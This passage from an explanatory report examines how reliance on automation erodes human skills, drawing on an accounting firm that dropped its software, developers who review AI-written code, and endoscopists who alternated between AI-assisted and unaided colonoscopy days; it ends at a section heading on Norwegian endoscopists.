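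Lost skill was only part of the problem. The new system lacked a necessary function, and the one accountant AccComp had made responsible for keeping up with the rules left soon after the decision to drop the software. Amy's remark is also about not knowing what the old software had been doing, which differs from being unable to do the calculation. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also report several occasions when the accountants did not know how to calculate or report depreciation.

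### Relearning the work

The accountants could still open old client records in the discontinued software. They copied its report forms into Excel and worked backwards from the figures to the rules behind them. They also studied the software's manual and the tax regulations, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. AccComp held workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. They wrote manuals for future use, and the firm bought advice from the vendor on the hardest cases.

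By mid-2017, about two years after the change, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues saw a clear improvement in the accountants' skills. They based this on interviews, since nobody tested the accountants. The improvement was far slower than the recovery of flying skill that Puentes reported, which happened within minutes, and too slow to help an office during a three-week outage. Some of the delay came from discovering the problem late, and the accountants were learning some things for the first time.

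AccComp recovered partly because its old vendor was still in business and willing to help. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the firm would have lost the software and, at the same time, the experts who understood it.

### What the interviews can show

The researchers found the problem by chance. They went to AccComp in November 2016 to ask how automation was changing accountants' work, and three experienced accountants told them they were struggling without the old software. By September 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at the vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms. When the researchers returned to ask about lost skills, they avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee used it first.

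All the interviews took place after the software was taken away, so the account of the earlier years depends on memory. Nobody measured the accountants' skills before, during or after they used the software. The errors are firmer evidence because clients and the tax agency noticed them independently of what the accountants later said.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that only four of their interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. Two of them, Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, and John, the team leader, had known the work before the software arrived. The other two, Amy and Mary, joined the department around the time AccComp introduced it. According to the 2018 paper, one accountant, evidently Amy, had never had the manual skills, which makes her case never-skilling rather than skill loss. The evidence that the software made people lose a skill therefore comes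 mainly from Sue and John.

The larger worry in accounting may now be never-skilling, where new accountants don't develop skills in the first place. Jędrzejka's *The AI paradox* argues that automating basic tasks disrupts how accountants develop expertise, and Accounting Today's *AI raising concerns of skill erosion in entry level* reports similar concerns within the profession. Neither measures how much less new accountants learn.

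A single case can prove that something is possible and suggest how it happens, but it can't show how common it is. AccComp attracted attention because things went wrong. Firms that drop their software without trouble have nothing notable to report, and those that run into trouble have good reason to keep quiet.

### How reliance feeds on itself

To explain the loss, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew a causal loop diagram, which shows how several things influence one another in a circle. An arrow gets a plus sign if an increase in one thing increases the next, and a minus sign if it reduces the next. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, meaning it counteracts a change, and one with an even number is reinforcing, meaning it amplifies a change.

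They started from a general pattern called "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix relieves a problem while weakening people's ability to solve it properly. One of their examples is drinking coffee to make up for poor sleep. At AccComp, the problem was difficult and tedious fixed-asset work. Accountants could make it easier by becoming good at it or by leaving it to the software.

| Loop | How it runs | Type |
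|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Harder work → more attention to the task → more skill → easier work | Balancing |
| Reliance | Harder work → more reliance on software → easier work | Balancing |
| Individual skill erosion | More reliance → more complacency → less attention → less skill → harder work → more reliance | Reinforcing |
| Organisational skill erosion | More reliance → better performance → complacent managers → less enforcement of training → less attention → less skill → harder work → more reliance | Reinforcing |

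Complacency here means assuming that all is well without knowing whether it is. It weakened three kinds of attention:

- **Awareness of the activity.** The accountants stopped following how the software reached its figures. It had a help function that explained each step, which they rarely opened.
- **Upkeep of competence.** They stopped trying to keep up with tax law. Amy often tuned out during internal training because the rules were already "thought out behind the software".
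- **Assessment of outputs.** They stopped examining the reports. One accountant described checking them only roughly and mostly trusting that they were right.

Because the accountants paid less attention to the task, they forgot what they had known and missed what had changed. The work then became harder to do or even understand without the software, which gave them more reason to rely on it.

The least obvious step in the loop is the one from lost skill to harder work. While the software ran, the work felt easy however little the accountants knew. They would have felt the difficulty only if they had tried to do the work themselves or to understand a report in detail, which they had little reason to do while they had the software. The loop is therefore a better explanation of why they did not go back to doing the work by hand than of any steady increase in reliance.

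The diagram contains no numbers, so it doesn't show how fast skill fades or how much checking would preserve it. The researchers showed it to four people at two other accounting companies, in sessions of 60 and 90 minutes, to see whether it made sense outside AccComp. The participants found it convincing and said that lost skill was a real problem in their field. But the researchers had chosen them partly for their interest in the subject and had sent them a summary of the model beforehand. Their agreement shows that practitioners recognise the description, but tracking the skills of staff at several firms over time would provide stronger evidence.

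### Why nobody noticed

The software almost never made mistakes. The tax office had regularly queried errors and unclear items in the reports before AccComp bought it, but rarely did afterwards. The accountants took this as a sign that all was well, though it only showed that the reports were good. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, that the system was in a way "too perfect".

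Managers also saw good results, because the accountants had more time for other work. As a precaution, the firm had put one accountant in charge of attending outside courses and training the others, but it only encouraged the rest to attend those courses and never assessed their fixed-asset skills. Even a short test without the software would probably have revealed the loss of skill.

The managers who chose the new system did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old one. They thought a fixed-asset accountant "should be able to do this", Rinta-Kahila told iTnews' *AI and skillsets*. Carol, who ran the accounting unit and knew the work well, learned otherwise when she asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from and was told they were from the software's report.

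AccComp's managers did not know their accountants had lost skills, whereas the managers in Gan and Gan's model accept the loss to save money. A test may be a sufficient remedy for an organisation that does not know its staff have lost a skill, but one that has knowingly let the skill go may need a rule. AccComp also chose when to withdraw its software, so it could have retrained its accountants first.

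### Responsible for the work but out of practice

The accountants had strong reasons to care about the reports. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, misconduct in tax reporting can lead to higher taxes for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. Yet this responsibility did not keep them in practice. The law penalises wrong reports, and the software's reports were almost always right, so accountants could stay out of trouble by trusting it, without knowing how to produce the figures themselves.

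The same applies to a caseworker who must sign every benefit decision. If the software is usually more accurate than she is, having to sign gives her little reason to work through each claim herself. If she were personally liable, she might read the difficult cases more closely, but she might also be more reluctant to overrule the software.

The accountants had a duty to check each report the software produced before it went to the tax office, but they passed reports on with barely a look. That is very close to rubber-stamping. However, AccComp relied on a general duty, and neither paper mentions a formal approval step at which an accountant had to record a judgment. In his 2024 article, Rinta-Kahila says that the accountants no longer bothered to check the outgoing reports for accuracy, which amounts to no review at all. The case is good evidence that assigning responsibility does not preserve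 skill, and fairly good evidence that approving outputs unread would not either, since clicking "approve" would hardly have taught the accountants to allocate depreciation.

This case is poor evidence against careful review, because hardly any of the accountants were doing it. One accountant said that checking tax figures in Excel after the change was painstaking but made the whole process clearer to her. This suggests recalculating a result can teach something that glancing at it does not. But the accountants were also taking courses and doing the work by hand at the time, so it is unknown how much the checking alone helped.

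The software's explanations did not preserve the skill either. The software followed fixed rules, so it could show exactly how it arrived at a figure, which many AI systems cannot do. AccComp's accountants could therefore interpret its output, an ability the EU AI Act requires of overseers, but they seldom looked at the explanations because their work did not require it.

Ruissalo's *Transition to Human-AI Work* describes an AI system at another Finnish accounting company that predicts how to enter purchase invoices in the accounts. When its confidence falls below a set threshold, it lists the invoice for an accountant to correct or confirm. This gives the accountant a specific question to answer, so it should provide more practice than forwarding a finished report. But an accountant who sees only these low-confidence invoices may have little chance to learn the ordinary ones, and gets no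 practice in spotting errors that the system makes with high confidence.

Penttinen and Joona Ruissalo, another of the researchers, proposed stronger checks to Athow. Employees would justify outputs in periodic audits, solve unusual cases together and train without automation. Unlike approving an output, all of these require people to reason about the work. It is not yet known whether they preserve skill, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call for case studies to find out.

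### Obsolete skills and skills still needed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think some skills can be lost without harm. Typing has replaced cursive handwriting, and drivers of automatic cars do not need to change gears by hand. Keeping up obsolete skills takes time that people could spend learning more useful ones. The loss does harm when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to take over if the automation fails.

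By that standard, AccComp's accountants still needed the skill. They were legally responsible for the reports, and a director at the national association said every accountant should be able to manage depreciation. But in the 2018 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues questioned whether such skills were worth maintaining if the work was going to become more automated anyway. AccComp's accounting manager said profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the way forward, though he also said he could never undervalue know-how. He still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on his team's complacency.

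Whether a skill is obsolete also depends on what happens later. From 2008 to 2015, AccComp could produce correct reports without accountants who knew how to calculate them. Then its own management removed the software, and the firm needed the skill again. Handwriting and gear-changing seem safer to give up because few people expect to lose their keyboards or automatic cars, and those who did could relearn the skill without much harm. Athow quotes Penttinen as saying that something redundant today may not be redundant in the future. He recommends that companies consider how likely a tool is to become unavailable and which of their own decisions might remove it. They would then need to weigh that risk against the effort of keeping people in practice. AccComp never did this because it assumed that its accountants still had the skill.

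## Software developers who review code written by AI

AccComp's accountants were supposed to check their software's reports, but apparently no formal step required them to. Many software companies have such a step, called code review. A developer submits a change to a program as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments on it and decides whether to approve it. Code review is a form of required review when a company lets no change into its shared code without it.

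AI has made code review a much larger part of the job. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, which engineers then approve, up from about half in late 2025. The figure is self-reported by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It also measures the amount of code, not the effort, so a hundred routine lines count for more than one line that took a developer all day to get right.

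Developers who review AI-written code write little code themselves, so much of their remaining practice comes from reviewing. Software is therefore the most direct test of whether reviewing keeps people able to do the work.

Organisations disagree about whether to keep human review at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies such as OpenAI and StrongDM have built systems in which AI agents develop software with little or no human involvement, and that StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review. Guidelines from Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request.

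### What reviewers now do

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. Developers have long used code review to spread knowledge through a team as well as to catch defects. The survey asked those who had worked before AI-assisted coding how review had changed:

| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agree | Disagree |
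|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted to higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Reviewing drains me more | 56% | 24% |
| Review is less valuable for learning new ways to code | 50% | 28% |
| Review is less valuable for keeping up my understanding of the code | 43% | 38% |

The last difference was not statistically significant, and some interviewees still relied on review to know what was happening in their product. But 47 percent said they now fell short more often of the thorough review they wanted, while 19 percent said they did so less often. One interviewee said that many people rubber-stamp pull requests, and another said that colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

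A reviewer who focuses on design gets valuable practice in judging designs but less practice in following code line by line, a skill she would need to find a fault without AI.

Many reviewers also use AI to review. In the survey, 82 percent had done so, and of those asked how they used it, 79 percent had it help them understand a change or guide their review. Almost a quarter let it post comments they hadn't edited. A rule that a person must approve every change therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone practises reading code unaided. If the AI goes down, these developers lose its help with both writing and reviewing code.

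These are opinions from the 9 percent of invited developers who responded, and nobody tested their skills. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. In its survey, 89.8 percent of respondents said they always or often verified AI-generated code, yet 64.2 percent named skill degradation as a challenge. The paper cautions that such answers do not establish a measurable change in ability.

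### Learning a new library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 developers who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio. Trio is a package of ready-made Python code for writing programs that run other tasks while one is waiting. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short coding tasks with Trio, using the instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant that could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

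The developers who had AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily have been chance.

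The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they offer a plausible explanation. Both groups read a good deal of code during the tasks, but the group without AI ran into more errors, a median of three per person compared with one, and had to fix them. If that is right, it counts against the argument for review as practice, because approving finished code involves plenty of reading and much less debugging.

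Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
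| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The approach in the last row is the closest to careful review, and its score is higher than the average for developers who had no AI. But only two developers used it. The developers also chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been more curious or better prepared.

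Developers who typed out the AI's code by hand did not score notably better on the quiz than those who pasted it. This is evidence against making caseworkers type out the software's proposed decisions to help them learn.

The participants in this experiment were learning Trio, which none of them knew beforehand, so the result is evidence of never-skilling. It does not show that developers lose skills they already have. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but the paper's table lists 29 of the 52 as having coded for at least seven years. Participants who worked without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, which suggests that experienced developers also learn less about a new tool when AI handles it.

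The quiz came right after the tasks, so it is unknown whether the gap would last. The participants also received a flat fee and had no job that depended on knowing Trio.

Employers who plan practice without AI may find that some people use it anyway, as happened in the pilot studies. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. After Shen and Tamkin made the rule more explicit, about 25 percent still did. The researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

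### Writing code compared with reviewing it

In an experiment described in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), programming students who used AI learned less than those who didn't, but forgot at the same rate. Students with AI scored 89 percent on a coding assignment, and those without it scored 69 percent. On a quiz about the content afterwards, the AI group scored 41 percent and the others scored 53 percent. The gap was the same 48 hours later.

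*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing review with writing. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited the code directly, while they gave instructions and accepted or rejected each edit. The others had a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own program, mostly without seeing it.

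The students who used the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their programs much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They could inspect every edit and read a summary of what the agent had done. Those who accepted edits automatically or pasted their instructions into the agent tended to understand least.

Finally, all the students had to add features to their own program with only the limited chatbot. The agent group did slightly better because they started from more complete code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that head start, the agent group did worse. The adjustment calls for some caution because the agent created the head start. An employer might care more about the unadjusted result, in which the people who had reviewed the AI's code could still extend it.

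Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding one's own code from having a general skill. An excellent programmer may still not know how a particular program works because she did not write it. Careful review of that program might fix this, but more programming practice would not.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 participants, including students, academics and professional developers, to write one short piece of code themselves and produce another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both. Participants found 11 percent more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished searching it 20 percent faster. Those who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

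Searching for planted errors is a form of review, so this experiment suggests that writing code makes people better at reviewing it. Requiring review as practice works only if reviewing code also keeps people able to write and debug it. The closest support is a study of 15 people by Qiao and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues describe. An AI assistant improved the participants' performance but not their understanding of the code, though those who frequently verified its work understood the code better. The study was small and didn't randomly assign participants to verify the work, so it could easily be that those who understood the code better found it easier to check.

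People may retain more if they expect to work unaided later. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments in which relying on an external aid lowered people's scores on a memory test when the test was a surprise, but hardly at all when they knew it was coming. Balepur's students did not know that questions would follow, but Shen and Tamkin's developers did, according to Anthropic, and the AI group still learned less. They were also told to work fast, as many developers are.

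No study published by autumn 2026 appears to have tested whether reviewing AI-written code for months preserves developers' ability to write or debug code without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers for 28 months, until AI wrote most of their code, but examined where the added work went. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) cites a review of 39 studies that found most research on AI assistants and developer productivity did not follow people over time. It also questions whether results from students apply to professionals, who work on old code with unclear requirements and real consequences for failure.

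Even theoretical work tends to assume that review preserves skill. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm chooses how much to "engage" each worker, through deeper review or hands-on work, and engagement builds skill or slows its loss. If an hour of review preserves much less skill than an hour of writing code, a firm could follow the model and still end up with people who cannot take over from the AI.

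### Giving up sooner

When people do badly after losing an AI, they may have stopped trying before they reached the limit of their ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a preprint from April, separated the two by letting people skip questions. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants worked through a set of problems with an AI that would give them the answers, and the rest worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems:

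| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is more reliable than the first, which dropped people who solved too few of the early problems. That rule removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants whom the AI had helped, which exaggerated the gap between the groups. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with a test before introducing the AI. The difference in correct answers shrank to 6 percentage points but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping did not.

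Here too, results varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61 percent said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had never had the AI. The groups had done similarly well on the initial test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result.

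A session of 10 to 15 minutes is very unlikely to have destroyed anyone's ability to do fractions. The group without AI had just practised more, and the group with AI may have found working alone tiresome after getting instant answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months. Participants also lost nothing by skipping problems, whereas a developer whose company's website is down has far more reason to keep going.

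The drop in performance also appeared in a school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. According to a summary by Singh and colleagues, students with an unrestricted version solved more practice problems, but after it was withdrawn they scored below classmates who had never used it. Liu and colleagues write that a version designed to guide students through the work partly reduced the harm. These students were still learning the material, so the experiment is more relevant to training new developers than to keeping experienced ones in practice.

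### When the usual AI is unavailable

Developers can lose access to an AI when its supplier has an outage, their employer bans it for confidential work, or a business relationship ends. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has long offered models from several companies, so its users stood to lose OpenAI's models but could still get AI help from the others. They also had about eleven weeks' notice, enough time to try the alternatives.

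Developers who lose access to a model would naturally switch to another, which is a serious objection to keeping them in practice for the sake of fallback capacity. A second subscription costs less than having engineers write code by hand, and the second model can take over within minutes and produce nearly as much code as usual. Developers may not need a fallback during a short outage, since most new features can wait a few hours.

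How well a second model protects a company depends on how often both fail together. Write p for the share of time each model is unavailable, and c for the share of that downtime with a cause that affects both. If the remaining failures are independent, the share of time without either model is roughly:

cp + (1 − c)²p²

If two models are each unavailable 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their outages have no common causes, both would be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each model's downtime has a common cause, that overlap rises to about nine and a half hours. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a small share of common causes can matter more than the reliability of either model.

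Two AI suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company, or a developer may reach both suppliers' models through the same editor or login. A failure of the employer's network cuts off both models, and so does an order to stop sending code to outside AI services. When a popular model goes down, its users may overload the alternatives.

A model run on the company's own computers avoids several of these problems, though it may be weaker. Oertel and colleagues used one in their experiment to protect participants' data. It failed all ten first attempts at a simple grade calculator when given only the task description, but it could solve all three of the experiment's tasks when given enough context. A developer using it as a fallback would have to notice the errors and know what context was missing.

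A second model is a good backup during an outage, but it helps less when the first model is available but wrong, because both may make the same mistake. Newman's interviewees said that AI often missed context in very large or old codebases, where some of the relevant knowledge is known only to the team. A competing model would lack that knowledge too. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the immediate problem but would have broken email viewing for nearly everyone. The team realised this only after adding the fix to the shared code.

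The hardest case is a fault in a live service when the AI is down or keeps proposing fixes that fail. A developer then has to diagnose the fault quickly in code she may not have written. She needs debugging skill and an understanding of that particular program, the two things that suffered most clearly in the experiments. Only some developers need to be able to do this at any given time, so a company could concentrate practice without AI on those on call for its critical services.

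An employer may have little incentive to maintain its developers' skills, much like the organisations in Gan and Gan's model. A second AI model removes the frequent, easy failures and leaves the rare ones that neither model can handle, so practice is useful less often. Competition for staff may strengthen the incentive, since developers who can change jobs prefer employers who help them build skills. But the model by Singh and colleagues predicts that this can lead firms to invest more in their stronger workers, who are worth the most to other employers, and not necessarily in the people who would have to take over.

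## Endoscopists who alternate between AI and unaided days

In the winter of 2021–22, four Polish endoscopy centres used AI on some days and not on others, which allowed a comparison of doctors' unaided work before and after AI was introduced. On the days without AI after its introduction, doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before. Studies of developers rarely include this comparison for experienced people doing their normal work.

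The arrangement also happened to test an alternative to required review, an unaided case quota, under which staff must handle a set share or number of real cases without the automated aid. A benefits office might, for example, switch off its software every Tuesday. The Polish centres worked without AI in nearly half of their cases, but detection still fell.

### What the AI marks on the screen

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. She looks for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. She can usually remove them during the same procedure.

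The standard measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or die from it. But the rate also depends on the patients, since older people and men tend to have more adenomas. If an endoscopist's rate drops from 30 to 25 percent, she may have searched less carefully, or she may have examined younger people.

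Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera's picture during the procedure and marks anything that resembles a polyp. In the German trial *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, the system put a blue square around each adenoma it detected. Other systems draw green boxes, and some add a sound. Many of the marks are false alarms. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, though most last only a moment.

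An endoscopist working with AI still has to steer the camera, rinse the lining and look behind folds, because the software can only mark what the camera shows. She then decides whether each marked spot is a polyp. She therefore does far more of the original work than a caseworker who receives a finished decision to approve. If even this kind of help weakens unaided performance, approving finished decisions would presumably protect it less.

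### Fewer adenomas on the days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at 2,177 diagnostic colonoscopies from September 2021 to March 2022. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. Their centres introduced AI in late November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system came on automatically on AI days and stayed off on other days. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

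| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI, on days without it | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI, on days with it | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

On days without AI, the rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop of about a fifth. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Most of the endoscopists did worse, and four did better.

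### A quota of nearly half the cases

Of the 1,382 procedures analysed after the centres introduced AI, doctors performed 648, or 47 percent, without it. In effect, the centres were running a large quota of unaided cases, although they had set it up to compare the two methods, not to keep doctors in practice. Short accounts of the result tend to leave out this alternation. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the paper it discusses, describe a fall after "routine exposure" to AI. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say it occurred "once AI was withdrawn", although the centres had not withdrawn it.

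If AI did cause the fall, working unaided on nearly half of all cases was not enough to prevent it. This makes it less likely that one case in ten would be enough. It does not show that quotas are useless, because no group of endoscopists used AI on every case, and such a group's unaided detection might have fallen further.

Lack of practice also fits the numbers poorly as an explanation. The 19 endoscopists averaged about 42 unaided diagnostic colonoscopies each in the three months before AI and about 34 in the three months after, when they also did others with AI. Their total unaided practice probably fell by more, since these counts omit screening procedures, which Poland suspended in January 2022. But they kept doing the task, unlike the people in the experiments that Arthur and colleagues pooled.

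### What else changed that winter

After AI was introduced, the date determined which patients had it. Patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so anything else that changed over the winter could have affected the comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients without AI were part of the randomisation.

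The largest known change came from the suspension of Poland's national screening programme on 1 January 2022. This gave the centres room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had different reasons for coming. Budzyń and colleagues could not tell whether they did, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 35 percent of patients examined before AI was introduced and 40 percent of those examined without it afterwards.

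The recorded differences between the two groups of patients probably explain little of the fall in detection. The later unaided patients were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), which would lower detection, but a larger share were men, which would raise it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. Age alone could explain a fall of 6 percentage points only if the share of patients aged 60 or over had dropped by nearly 30 points, which is very unlikely given those medians.

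Rushed examinations are harder to rule out as an explanation. Endoscopists see less when they withdraw the camera faster, and these centres had become busier with diagnostic work. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, so they could not check whether the doctors had sped up.

Detection on the AI days is another reason for doubt. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms. If patients and doctors had stayed the same, the centres' rate with AI should have been around 34 percent. It was 25.3 percent, lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier, though that difference could be chance. A change in the patients or the pace of work would have lowered detection on both kinds of day, with AI still adding its usual modest benefit, which roughly matches the figures. The doctors may also have searched less carefully on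 all days, with or without AI.

Results varied widely between the four centres. The figures for the later period follow from the paper's counts:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the others had less room to fall, but concede that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression can explain why rates fell most at Centres 1 and 3, but not why they fell at all four, unless the whole autumn had been unusually good. Without Centre 3, the overall drop shrinks to 4.5 points and is no longer statistically significant. Dropping the worst result after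 seeing the data is not a fair test, but it shows how much the overall finding depends on one centre.

The doctors also seem to have kept finding the most dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and more likely to become cancer, averaged 0.062 per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 on the later unaided days. Doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. This is somewhat reassuring, but the averages come from only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to reveal a modest decline.

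### Lost skill or less effort

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time cannot explain the fall, because the abilities of such experienced doctors would hardly change over a few months. The same reasoning makes it doubtful that three months was long enough for AI to erode skills they had practised for 27 years.

Their own explanation has more to do with effort. They assume that people who get used to AI support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. In another, on breast screening, doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Neither experiment tested how people work on days when they know the AI is off, but a habit of waiting for the AI to mark polyps could plausibly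 carry over to those days. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter to the journal, suspect that endoscopists come to look for the AI's markings instead of polyps.

Van de Sande and colleagues offer a less gloomy reading. They distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people get less practice at the part of the job that a tool handles and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole lining. In their view, this shift is harmless as long as the institution preserves the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how thoroughly the doctors in the Polish study exposed the lining, so their data cannot confirm that the doctors improved at anything else.

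A doctor who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs practice, but one who still recognises it and has stopped searching every fold may need feedback on her results. An extra unaided day may do nothing for her if she spends it waiting for marks that appear only when the AI is on.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori accepted most of their critics' points. They described the study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the decline might look worse if sessile serrated lesions were counted. The detection rate leaves out these flat growths, which are harder to spot. The three also agreed with another correspondent, Kyle Lam, that the effect on less experienced doctors deserves attention, and said there was little evidence on it.

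### Three years at one Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so here too around half of colonoscopies were done without AI. After matching similar patients, the researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without.

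The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls as results are above or below an expected rate. Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before AI improved in the rooms without it, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

This evidence is more encouraging for quotas, and it covers three years instead of three months. But every endoscopist in the comparison had access to AI, so larger gains from experience, taking part in a study, or other causes could have hidden a small loss caused by AI. Novices, who were excluded, might also have fared differently.

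Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that in the same data, doctors found more large adenomas and about twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. If so, a steady detection rate could hide a drop in the number of dangerous growths that doctors find.

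*Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from Okumura's group, points out that the cancers were few, 31 without AI and 16 with it, and averaged 20.6 millimetres across. An endoscopist would be unlikely to overlook one that large because the AI had drawn a box elsewhere, so differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. The reply also acknowledges that the endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes it hard to tell how AI affected their unaided work.

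### Norwegian endoscopists after the AI was removed

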